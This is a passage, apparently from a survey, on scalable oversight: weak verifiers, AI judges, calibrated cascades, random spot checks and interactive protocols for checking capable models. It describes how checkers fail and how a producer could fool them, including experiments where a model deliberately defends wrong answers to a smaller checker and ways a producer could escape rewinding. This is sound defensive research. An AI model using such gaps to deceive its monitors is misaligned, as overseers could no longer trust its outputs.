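For longer series, Scrivens proves that the expected number of accepted safe changes stays finite if the false-accept rate falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p > 1, where n counts the changes so far. The proof requires scores that overlap enough. Scrivens acknowledges that if the rate falls more slowly, as 1/(n ln² n) does, a classifier can keep the total risk finite and still accept safe changes without limit.

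The ceiling of 87 applies if the classifier gets the same amount of evidence about every change. With conditionally independent tests, the distance between the two bell curves would grow in proportion to the square root of the number of tests. The same risk budget allows about 3,000 acceptances with four such tests per change, 226,000 with 16, and about 600,000 with 25, which is more than with Scrivens's verifier. New evidence changes the distributions on which the limit depends. Scrivens argues that a group of diverse classifiers can't escape the limit because the group is itself a classifier, which is true if its members all use the same features of a change.

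The proposed verifier starts from a version of the system already shown to be safe in a defined set of situations. Let m be its safety margin, such as a robot's smallest distance from any obstacle, and L a limit on how much a change of one unit in the parameters can affect the margin. The verifier accepts any version whose parameters lie less than m/L from those of the starting version. If m and L are right, a change that small can't use up the margin, so α is zero in those situations.

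Like a classifier, this gate only accepts or rejects changes. It avoids the theorem's limit on classifiers because it measures distance from a version known to be safe, and every version within the permitted distance is safe. The classifier in the theorem uses only features on which safe and unsafe changes overlap.

Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by training 147,456 added parameters. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. All 50 versions tested inside the permitted distance were safe, though a true failure rate of up to about 6% could also produce that result. Of the 100 versions tested outside it, 92 were also safe.

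L was estimated by sampling, with a safety factor of five, so the guarantee depends on that estimate. The reported margin and L would allow a distance of 16.31/0.168 = 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. The eight unsafe versions were all more than 1.5 times the capped distance away. If any of them was within 97, the estimate of L was too low, and the verifier would have accepted an unsafe version without the cap.

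The figure of 500,000 counts accepted versions and doesn't measure improvement. All of those versions could lie close to the starting point, and a system that builds each change on the last soon reaches the edge of the permitted region. Scrivens calculates that only about two training steps would fit inside that region for a model with seven billion parameters. Going further would require another full verification to establish that a new starting point is safe.

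## Checkers that bring different evidence

A gate that runs 16 independent tests on each change can accept far more safe changes than a gate that runs one. Real checks usually share some of their errors, so a supervisor choosing a second check needs to know how much it would add to the first.

### The value of a second check

Let C again stand for whether an output is correct, and let W₁ and W₂ be the verdicts of two checks. Write H(C) for the uncertainty about C and H(C|W₁) for the average uncertainty that remains after the first verdict. Together the two verdicts provide

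I(C; W₁, W₂) = H(C) − H(C|W₁, W₂)

Adding and subtracting H(C|W₁) splits this into two parts:

I(C; W₁, W₂) = [H(C) − H(C|W₁)] + [H(C|W₁) − H(C|W₁, W₂)]

= I(C; W₁) + I(C; W₂|W₁)

This is the chain rule for mutual information. Its last term, the conditional mutual information, is the value of the second check, meaning the average uncertainty about correctness that it removes once the first verdict is known. A second check that copies the first verdict has zero value, however accurate it is.

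Suppose half of 1,000 outputs are correct and the first checker has β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, so its verdicts provide 0.28 bits. The supervisor can add either an accurate checker that repeats 170 of the first checker's 200 mistakes, or a weaker one whose mistakes are independent of the first checker's. Each of these two checkers has the same error rate on correct outputs as on wrong ones.

| Added checker | Right on its own | Information on its own | Information added | Outputs accepted by both | Share of those correct |
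|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but redundant | 82% | 0.32 bits | 0.04 bits | 480 | 82% |
| Weaker but independent | 70% | 0.12 bits | 0.08 bits | 310 | 90% |

The weaker checker adds nearly twice as much information, which helps sort the outputs. The two checkers agree on 620 outputs, where their verdict is right 90% of the time, and the other 380 need a closer look. The weaker checker doesn't help someone who has to judge every output, because the first checker is right more often when the two disagree. That person does best by following the first checker every time, which gives the right verdict for 80% of outputs.

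Even an independent checker adds less than it provides alone, because some of its information repeats what the first verdict has already given. Applying the chain rule in both orders gives the exact relation:

I(C; W₂|W₁) = I(C; W₂) − I(W₁; W₂) + I(W₁; W₂|C)

For the weaker checker, this is 0.119 − 0.042 + 0 = 0.077 bits.

The last term can also make a check useful when it would be useless alone. For example, a log that records only whether the first checker opened the wrong file gives no evidence about the output by itself. But if the first checker errs exactly when it opens the wrong file, the log and the verdict together show whether the output is correct in every case, so the log removes the 0.72 bits of uncertainty that remained after the verdict.

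### Another model's surprise

A model from another family is a convenient source of different evidence. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model answer a question and a second model read the answer without writing anything. At each token (a word or part of a word), the second model assigns a probability to what the first one wrote. For an answer of T tokens, the score is

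exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | question and earlier tokens))

A high score means the second model assigned the answer a low probability. For example, Llama-3-8B gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War (the correct year is 1941), and Qwen2.5-7B assigned "1942" a low probability.

Gorbett and Jana measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On MMLU, the average was 73% for the second model's score and 59% for the answering model's own uncertainty. When a model is confidently wrong, its own uncertainty is low and can't be used to detect the error.

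On MMLU, the second model's accuracy advantage over the first was only weakly correlated (0.12) with how well it detected the first model's errors. One of the best results, 90%, came from Qwen2.5-7B reading answers from OLMo-7B, a model of about the same size. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the correlation was 0.63. Gorbett and Jana suggest that recognising a wrong fact there requires knowledge that the answering model lacks, and that models of similar size may lack the same facts.

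The contrast between the two benchmarks is uncertain. The reported p-values correspond to about a dozen pairs of models on each, so the MMLU correlation could plausibly lie between −0.5 and 0.65, a range that includes the TriviaQA figure. In every pair, the second model was also at least as accurate as the model it checked, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a weak checker can judge a stronger model's work. In the pair with the smallest accuracy gap, one percentage point, the score did worse than chance on TriviaQA.

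How the second model checks also matters. When it solved arithmetic word problems itself and a program compared the two answers, detection rose from 62% to 90%, though this required it to write out a full solution. When asked directly whether an answer was correct, it scored 52% on MMLU, barely better than chance.

### Weighting many weak verifiers

A supervisor with several checkers has to decide how much weight to give each one. She could measure every β and α on labelled examples, but she often lacks labels. Weaver, a method from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), estimates these rates mainly from how often the checkers agree. It turns each checker's scores into acceptances and rejections, discards checkers that seem uninformative, and assumes the rest are conditionally independent.

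Let π be the share of answers that are correct, which Weaver estimates from labels on about 1% of the questions. If the assumption holds, checkers i and j both accept an answer with probability

πβᵢβⱼ + (1 − π)αᵢαⱼ

and checker i accepts with probability πβᵢ + (1 − π)αᵢ. A supervisor can count both kinds of acceptance without knowing which answers are correct. Weaver then searches for the values of β and α that best fit all these counts.

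Three checkers are enough to see why this works. Subtract the product of two checkers' acceptance rates from the rate at which they accept together, and the remainder is

cᵢⱼ = π(1 − π)(βᵢ − αᵢ)(βⱼ − αⱼ)

Combining the three remainders isolates one checker:

(β₁ − α₁)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / (π(1 − π)c₂₃)

Suppose half of the answers are correct and each checker accepts half of them. Checkers 1 and 2 both accept an answer 34% of the time. Checkers 1 and 3 both accept 31% of the time, as do checkers 2 and 3. Then c₁₂ = 0.09 and the other two remainders are each 0.06, so β₁ − α₁ = 0.6, provided checker 1 is better than chance. Because checker 1 accepts half of the answers, β₁ = 0.8 and α₁ = 0.2. The same calculation gives β₃ = 0.7 and α₃ = 0.3.

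Shared mistakes distort these estimates. Suppose the true rates stay the same, but checkers 1 and 2 share some errors and accept together 37% of the time. The formula now gives each of them a likelihood ratio of 5.5 instead of the true 4, and it lowers checker 3's from 2.3 to 2.1. The formula counts agreement on mistakes as evidence of accuracy, so it gives too much weight to checkers that repeat each other and too little to the one with different evidence.

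Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver with 33 reward models and AI judges. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general academic knowledge. The average results were:

| Method of choosing an answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver's highest-scoring answer | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 answers | 91.9% |

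An earlier abstract of *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* gave Weaver's average as 86.2%. Both figures are close to the 86.7% that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored with a single answer, but Weaver needed far more computation per question.

Weaver can succeed even though its independence assumption is false, because choosing among 100 answers only requires correct answers to score higher than wrong ones. But a supervisor deciding whether a single answer is safe to rely on would need the scores to be accurate probabilities, and errors the checkers share would make her overconfident.

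The gains shrank as more checkers were added. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute this to shared biases on hard examples, which also keep a panel's effective size small. The largest checker had 72 billion parameters, slightly more than the model that wrote the answers, so the experiment was not a test of very weak checkers. In a smaller version, where no model had more than about 8 billion parameters, Weaver averaged 70.0% and majority voting 57.2%.

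### What people know and models don't

People can bring knowledge the models lack. In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, participants who consulted a chat assistant did better than the assistant alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations about MMLU exam questions to find out why.

Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest.

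Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and accepts the assistant's answers to the rest. If the assistant is right on 70% of every kind of question, the pair gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79% right, nine percentage points more than the assistant alone. The gain is the share of questions that the person knows and the assistant gets wrong, so it shrinks to 0.6 points if the assistant is right 98% of the time. The person's knowledge is independent evidence, but it becomes less useful as the assistant improves. This strategy also never requires anyone to judge the assistant's reasoning.

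The conversations don't prove that participants used this strategy, because harder questions could also have led to longer conversations. The strategy also can't explain the gains on questions about a long story, which nobody had time to read. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on those questions.

They then ran two experiments of their own. In a preliminary one, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People using it were right 69% of the time, or 73% when they also saw its arguments for both answers.

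For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers to answer questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants read GPT-4's answers and could check them online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, online research made people more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong.

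Searching online gives people new evidence, but it helps them judge an answer only if their confidence rises more when the answer is right than when it is wrong. People also tend to favour information that fits what they already believe. These results concern simple forms of assistance and models from 2023, so they don't rule out better methods.

### Specialists who rule answers out

A specialist who can't answer a question that spans several fields may still be able to rule out an answer from her own. For instance, a cardiologist might be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgements to evaluate models on multiple-choice questions. Each option belongs to one specialist's field, and the evaluator asks a randomly chosen specialist whether the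 option in her field is correct. A "yes" gives the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one option.

Suppose there are four options and the specialists make no mistakes. If one specialist rules out a wrong option at random, a correct answer always survives and a wrong one survives two times in three, so survival multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 1.5. If a specialist in another field then rules out a different option, the combined factor is 3. A third ruling eliminates the last wrong option, so the surviving answer must be correct. Asking the same specialist three times would leave the factor at 1.5.

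These rulings can also measure a model's overall accuracy, A. With K options, the model picks the excluded one only if it is wrong, which has probability 1 − A, and if its wrong answer happens to be the one ruled out, which has probability 1/(K − 1). It therefore avoids the excluded option with probability

q = 1 − (1 − A)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If a model avoids the excluded option on 90% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. This estimate is right on average, but each ruling carries less information than a full answer. For a model with accuracy A on questions with K options, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A rulings to match the precision of one ordinary label. A model that is right on 70% of four-option questions needs 3.9 rulings per label, and one that is right on 20% of 16-option questions needs 71.

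Yin and colleagues generated the rulings from existing answer keys instead of using real specialists. On a task of sorting medical abstracts by disease, the estimate of a model's accuracy from ordinary labels was 70.4%, with a standard error of about 1.0 point. Adding the rulings reduced the standard error to 0.7 points. On a task with 16 industries and few examples, an estimate from rulings alone had a standard error of 16 points.

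Real specialists can be unsure, and their fields can overlap. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest using it in practice for debugging, because the engineers responsible for each component of a large system can often tell whether a fault came from their part.

### Showing the judge the source

The same judge can provide much more evidence if it sees the material that an answer should be consistent with. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) give the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. An AI judge read only this reply three separate times and found nothing wrong with it. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

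Kumar and colleagues had three models judge 1,100 claims with and without the source document. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it did much worse without the document than the cheapest did with it.

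More material is not always better. In a test on news summaries, Kumar and colleagues gave one judge the original article, a correct reference summary written by a person, both, or neither. The information column assumes that half of the sentences are faulty, which is close to their actual share:

| Material shown with the summary | Correct sentences flagged | Faulty sentences flagged | Information per verdict |
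|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 93% | 0.03 bits |
| Reference summary | 85% | 95% | 0.02 bits |
| Article | 31% | 84% | 0.22 bits |
| Article and reference summary | 70% | 93% | 0.07 bits |

The judge lost about two-thirds of its information when it received the reference summary along with the article. An ideal reader can't lose information by receiving more evidence, so the loss must come from how the judge used it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated the reference as complete and flagged true statements that the reference left out. A reference answer did help on questions with a single correct answer.

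An irrelevant document can also do harm. On another set of questions, the judge raised an average of 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer without a source, 7.5 with the right source, and 20.9 with a source from a different question. When the judge saw only the three sentences of the right source closest to each claim, about a tenth of the text, it found almost as many errors as with the whole source and raised slightly more false complaints.

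An uninformed judge can also make the work it reviews worse. In a test of instruction following, models' initial responses met 84% of the requirements. After the models revised using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, their responses met only 70%. When the models were simply asked to revise, without feedback, their responses met 87%.

Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running most of the experiments, and 32 of the 81 they tested met the thresholds they had set. The comparison on 1,100 claims is the most reliable result because it uses existing human labels. The news-summary figures depend partly on another model's decisions about whether a judge's complaint matched a known error. A judge with access to the source may still use it poorly. On dialogue and very long documents, the source improved balanced accuracy by less than 0.03. Similarly, the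 image-judging models in *Verification Mirage* often failed to use a coordinate that was enough to answer the question.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

Expert judgements are expensive, so evaluators often use an AI judge to estimate how many of a new model's answers are correct. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many expert judgements this can save.

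The evaluator has expert labels for a small random sample of answers and the judge's verdicts for a very large one. She averages the verdicts over the large sample, then uses the small sample to correct for the judge's bias. Each label or verdict is recorded as 1 for "correct" or 0 for "wrong", and ρ is the correlation between the two. For the same precision, the best version of this method needs 1 − ρ² times as many labels as an evaluation without a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using the same data can do better.

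Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the judge has β = 0.9 and α = 0.1, so the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. Then ρ² = 0.39, and 610 labels with the judge give the same precision as 1,000 without it. If β were 0.8 and α were 0.2, the evaluator would need about 830 labels.

The main theorem covers any judge whose verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. For such a judge, ρ² is at most one half, so the evaluator still needs at least half the labels.

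The reason is easiest to see when mistakes are rare. Suppose the model makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers and the judge makes at least 10 mistakes in assessing them. At best, the judge flags all 10 wrong answers and 10 correct ones. ρ² is then close to the share of wrong answers that the judge flags multiplied by the share of its flags that are justified, here 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. If the judge misses some of the wrong answers, the product is lower. A judge that makes only 5 mistakes can, at best, flag all 10 wrong answers and 5 correct ones, so ρ² is about 1 × 10/15 = 2/3 and the evaluator needs about a third of the labels.

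In experiments on MMLU and on a test of chatbot responses, the saving was usually less than half, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model. With accept-or-reject verdicts, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

Without any expert labels, a judge can even rank models backwards. Suppose the judge's answers to two-choice questions serve as the answer key, and every model correctly answers all the questions that the judge gets right, plus some others. Each additional correct answer differs from the judge's and counts as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score.

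The theorem limits the savings when estimating an average, but not the evidence about a single answer. In the example with β = 0.9 and α = 0.1, one acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 9. The limit also doesn't apply where checking is much easier than answering, because the judge can be right more often than the model.

An evaluator with reliable outside knowledge of β and α would also avoid the limit, because the theorem assumes that the evaluator must learn the judge's errors from the labelled sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both rates in estimating a model's quality and allows them to differ between groups of outputs. Errors in the assumed rates would carry over into the estimate.

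### When to call a stronger checker

A supervisor checking individual outputs can reserve the more laborious check for cases that the weak check leaves uncertain. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out the best rule for this in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. They assume that the weak check gives each output a calibrated score w, meaning that outputs with a score of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time.

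Set the cost of a strong check at 1. Let λ₁ be the penalty for accepting wrong outputs and λ₂ the penalty for rejecting correct ones, with both errors measured as shares of the wrong and the correct outputs. If a share π of all outputs is correct, the expected costs for an output with score w are:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Call the strong checker | 1 |
| Accept without calling it | λ₁(1 − w)/(1 − π) |
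| Reject without calling it | λ₂w/π |

Choosing the action with the lowest expected loss for each score produces two thresholds. With π = 0.5, λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 5, the supervisor should accept outputs that score above 0.95, reject those below 0.10 and send the rest to the strong checker.

One verdict from the checker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.2 never settles a case under this rule, because it moves the probability of correctness from 0.5 to only 0.8 or 0.2. Three conditionally independent checks of the same quality would settle 52% of cases, since that probability is 0.985 if all three accept and 0.015 if all three reject. Three copies of one check would settle no cases, but a supervisor who mistook them for independent checks would accept 20% of wrong outputs without calling the strong checker, rather than the 0.8% she expected.

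A calibrated check can still be useless. One that gives every output a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated if half of the outputs are correct, but it sends every case to the strong checker. How much a check reduces the strong checker's work depends on how often its scores are close to 0 or 1, which Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that doesn't need calibrated scores. The supervisor sets limits on the two kinds of error, and the algorithm adjusts the thresholds as the strong checker returns verdicts. It also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong checker, since it would otherwise never discover mistakes among them. They prove that both error rates stay within the chosen limits, apart from a margin for finite samples. According to the conference summary of *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, the algorithm was as reliable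 on Sudoku puzzles as checking everything with the strong checker, with roughly half as many calls to it.

The guarantee treats the strong checker's verdict as the truth. For Sudoku, a program can check the answer exactly. If the strong checker is a person who overlooks the same mistakes as the weak check, the algorithm will count those mistakes as correct, and the measured error rates will be lower than the true ones.

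## Random spot checks with a known chance of catching an error

A supervisor usually has to estimate a checker's false-accept rate from labelled examples, and the estimate can fail when the producer learns which mistakes get through. For some tasks, there is a provable limit on this rate that holds for every possible wrong answer. The checker picks a question at random after the producer has committed to an answer, and any wrong answer fails at least a known share of the possible questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses such checks to design a protocol for a person questioning a far more capable language model.

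### Checking a matrix product

Suppose a model outputs a table C as the product of two square tables of numbers, A and B. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test for such products in 1977. The checker draws a column t of random zeros and ones, multiplies it by B, multiplies the result by A, and compares the final column with C times t. If AB = C, the two columns always match.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the model's answer C has 13 as its last entry. With t = (1, 1), A(Bt) is (10, 22) and Ct is (10, 23), so the check catches the error. With t = (1, 0), both are (4, 10), so the check misses the error.

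In general, let D = AB − C, and suppose that the entry of D in row j and column k is not zero. The check passes only if every entry of Dt is zero. Entry j of Dt is

(a sum that does not involve t_k) + D_jk × t_k

Switching t_k from 0 to 1 changes this total by D_jk, so the total can be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2, wherever the error is.

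A wrong product has at most a (1/2)⁷ = 1/128 chance of passing seven checks, each with a new random column. A correct product always passes, so passing all seven multiplies the odds that the product is correct by at least 128. For tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, seven checks take about 21 million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion.

*Maverick* (2026) applies the test to language-model computations run on someone else's computers and draws the random numbers from a wider range. In arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by 101, a wrong product then passes with probability at most 1/101, so one check is enough to keep the chance of missing it below 1%.

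The random column t carries no information about whether C is correct, but checking with it produces evidence because the model cannot tailor C to it. If t were fixed in advance at (1, 0), a C with a correct first column would pass whatever its second column contained. When the checker draws t after C is fixed, the worst-case false-accept rate is at most 1/2 for any wrong C, and separate draws make the checks conditionally independent. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because A, B and C already determine whether the claim is true, and the check reduces the computation needed to test it.

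### Deciding when to accept

In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, the claim stays fixed while the person asks the model for details and checks them, for a limited number of rounds. Before each check, she needs an upper bound q on the probability that a false claim would pass it, whatever the model replies. She keeps an evidence value M, which starts at 1, and multiplies it by 1/q after each pass. If a check fails, she rejects the claim and the review ends. Questions that only ask for clarification leave M unchanged.

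To keep the probability of accepting a false claim at or below δ, she accepts only when M reaches 1/δ and rejects if the rounds run out first. For δ = 1%, the threshold is 100, and seven passes of Freivalds' check give M = 2⁷ = 128.

To see why the limit holds, suppose the claim is false. After any history of questions and replies, the next check passes with probability at most q, and a failure sets M to zero. Hence

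expected next M = P(pass) × M/q ≤ q × M/q = M

A test supermartingale is a quantity that starts at 1, is never negative, and has an expected next value that never exceeds its current value. As in Wald's sequential test, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, because its average can't rise above 1.

Here, though, the checks don't have to be independent. The model may adapt each reply to everything said so far, as long as the bound q holds after every history. The person may also stop whenever she likes, provided she accepts only at the threshold. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain this in terms of gambling. M is the wealth of a gambler whose bets are fair or unfavorable, and however she decides when to leave the casino, she has at most a 1% chance of multiplying her money by 100.

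An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if the tester keeps looking at the data and stops at the first good result. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) addresses the same problem in programs that generate and check outputs until one seems good enough. It also uses a running evidence value, but calibrates it on labelled or reference data, so the guarantee depends on how well those data represent the outputs in use. The bound for Freivalds' check comes from algebra and needs no calibration data.

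The 1% limit applies to one review of one claim. If a model revises its answer after each rejection and submits up to 20 answers, all wrong, the chance that the person accepts one can be as high as 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

### Errors that are hard to hit

Zhang and colleagues also consider a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example, that a particular speaker's two sessions don't overlap. She then picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records.

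Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them. A random draw misses the broken requirement 95% of the time. If the organiser may draw the same requirement again, she needs 90 draws to bring the chance of missing it below 1%, because 0.95⁸⁹ is still slightly above 0.01. Reading all 20 requirements once would settle the question. Even if she avoids repeats, she still has a 5% chance of missing the broken requirement after reading 19.

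The number of passes depends on how many of the possible checks would expose the error:

| Share of possible checks that expose the error | Passes needed for a 1% error |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 7 |
| 1/4 | 17 |
| 1/10 | 44 |
| 1/20 | 90 |
| 1/100 | 459 |

Random checks therefore save work only if the structure of the task makes every error likely to show up in a check. Freivalds' check has this property because multiplying C by a random column combines many of C's entries, so one wrong entry changes the result for at least half of all possible columns. A double-booked speaker affects only one or two requirements on the organiser's list, so checking a few requirements at random can easily miss the error.

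A larger schedule makes the problem worse. A schedule of ten sessions has 100 requirements, one for each session's availability and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organiser who carries out 90% of her checks correctly would need 332 passes to reach a 5% error.

She might prefer to follow up entries that look suspicious. She can do this under the protocol if she also asks random questions with a fixed probability and the model can't tell which questions are random. But the guarantee counts only the random questions, because nobody knows how often the follow-up questions would expose a conflict. If only one question in five is random, she needs 1,663 passes.

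Choosing checks better can sometimes raise the chance of catching an error. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) considers a client who wants to verify a neural network's output without repeating the whole computation. Checking one random unit often misses the error, because a unit in an early layer may be correct even when the final output is wrong. The paper proposes a check that starts at a random unit in the output layer and follows a random path back to the input, testing each unit along the way against the units that feed into it.

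### When the person makes mistakes

People sometimes carry out a check wrongly. Let c be a lower limit on the probability that the person carries out each check correctly. In the worst case, every mistake lets a false claim pass, so the bound on a false pass rises from q to

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

With Freivalds' check and c = 0.97, q̄ is 0.515. Seven passes are still enough for a 1% error, because 0.515⁷ = 0.96%.

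Mistakes do more harm to true claims, because one failed check ends the review. If every mistake makes a true claim fail, the claim passes all seven checks only 0.97⁷ = 81% of the time. The model must also supply adequate details for each check. If it does so 99% of the time, the figure falls to 75%.

More checks lower the chance of accepting a false claim, but also the chance of accepting a true one. With c = 0.97 and a model that always answers adequately, keeping the chance of accepting a false claim to 1% requires at least seven checks, while accepting 80% of true claims allows at most seven. Accepting 90% of true claims would allow at most three, so no number of checks could meet both that target and the 1% limit.

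She could accept most of the true claims she would otherwise wrongly reject by repeating any failed calculation with the same random column and rejecting the claim only if it fails twice. If her slips are independent, eight checks then keep the false-accept rate below 1%, and she accepts at least 99% of true claims. If she repeats the same slip, the second attempt doesn't help.

The limit c is hard to establish because it must hold at every point in the review, even if the model gives accurate replies in a form designed to confuse her. An average success rate from a group of volunteers would not be enough.

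### One large check or several small ones

A person could instead check the whole claim at once, for example by multiplying the matrices herself. This catches every error if she does it correctly. But if she makes a mistake 6% of the time, and her mistake can hide an error in the claim, the bound on her false-accept rate is 6%. With several small checks, a false claim is accepted only if it passes every check, so their bounds multiply.

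Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches for matrices with 20 rows and columns. The reviewer has an arithmetic tool and the same total effort in both cases. She wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones:

| | Direct multiplication | Five Freivalds checks |
|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted, at most | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| True claims accepted, at least | 93.8% | 91.1% |
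| Meets both targets | No | Yes |

The small checks work here only because each one is much easier than multiplying directly. To meet both targets, the reviewer must do each small check correctly about 98.9% of the time, compared with 95% for direct multiplication.

These reliabilities are assumptions. The calculation uses the formula

c = f × exp(−load/r)

where f rises with effort and expertise, r rises with expertise, and the load measures how much the person must read and keep in mind. Direct multiplication has an assumed load of 0.20, and each small check a load of 0.010 to 0.014. If the load of direct multiplication were 0.10, it would accept at most 3.4% of false claims and at least 96.6% of true ones, which beats the small checks on true claims and also meets both targets. The example also caps f at 0.995, a level that a fifth of the total effort already reaches, so dividing the effort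 among five checks costs nothing.

The saving in arithmetic is modest for matrices of this size. Five checks take 11,700 additions and multiplications, while direct multiplication takes 15,600. The seven checks needed for a 1% error would take 16,380, which is more than direct multiplication.

Results with human judges are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by William Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

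### Simulations with two models

The protocol's simulations come mainly from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) and involve no human participants. One model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims that can be checked separately. A second model accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. The protocol succeeds if answers that the second model accepts and the first never changes are correct more often than the rest.

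The researchers used 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder and broader test. The acceptance rates below refer to the producer's initial answers, and the likelihood ratios follow from them:

| Questions | Producer and checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
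| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 3 of 8 | 1.5 |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |

The same pair of Claude models gave useful verdicts on GPQA Diamond but not on HLE, where Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check the harder claims. The likelihood ratio of 12 for GPT-5.4-mini is a rough estimate because the model accepted only 2 of 45 wrong answers, and the Gemini producer made too few mistakes on GPQA Diamond to estimate a ratio.

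In two further tests, Sonnet received the correct answer to each GPQA Diamond question and defended a wrong one on purpose. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences in the first test. In the second, Sonnet was also told that the checker was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 9.1%, a difference that chance could explain. A producer trained to deceive might succeed more often than Sonnet did in either test.

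These results don't test the theorem, because the checking model drew no random checks, kept no evidence value and could accept an answer without making any queries. Sedoc and colleagues state that the formal guarantees don't apply to such models.

### Rewinding the producer

Another line of research uses random checks on computations that depend on many separate judgements. Suppose a model decides whether a company broke a law by combining 10,000 small judgements about its records. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls such a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small share of the judgements are changed. If the output changes only when more than 30% of them are wrong, a false conclusion needs more than 3,000 wrong judgements, and 13 random checks will hit at least one of them 99% of the time. If one wrong judgement could change the conclusion, the supervisor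 has to check them all.

The checker must also confirm that the conclusion follows from the recorded judgements, without reading the whole record. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) have the producer store the record in an error-correcting code, which lengthens it so that the encoded versions of any two different records differ in many places. The checker can then easily catch a false record by reading a few entries.

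If the checker asks for those entries one at a time, a dishonest producer could adapt its later replies to the earlier questions. But developers control the computer on which a model runs, so the checker can save the producer's state just after the producer has finalized its record, and restore that state before every question. Each reply then can't depend on the other questions, which makes the replies equivalent to entries read from a record written in advance. This protection fails if the producer can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset.

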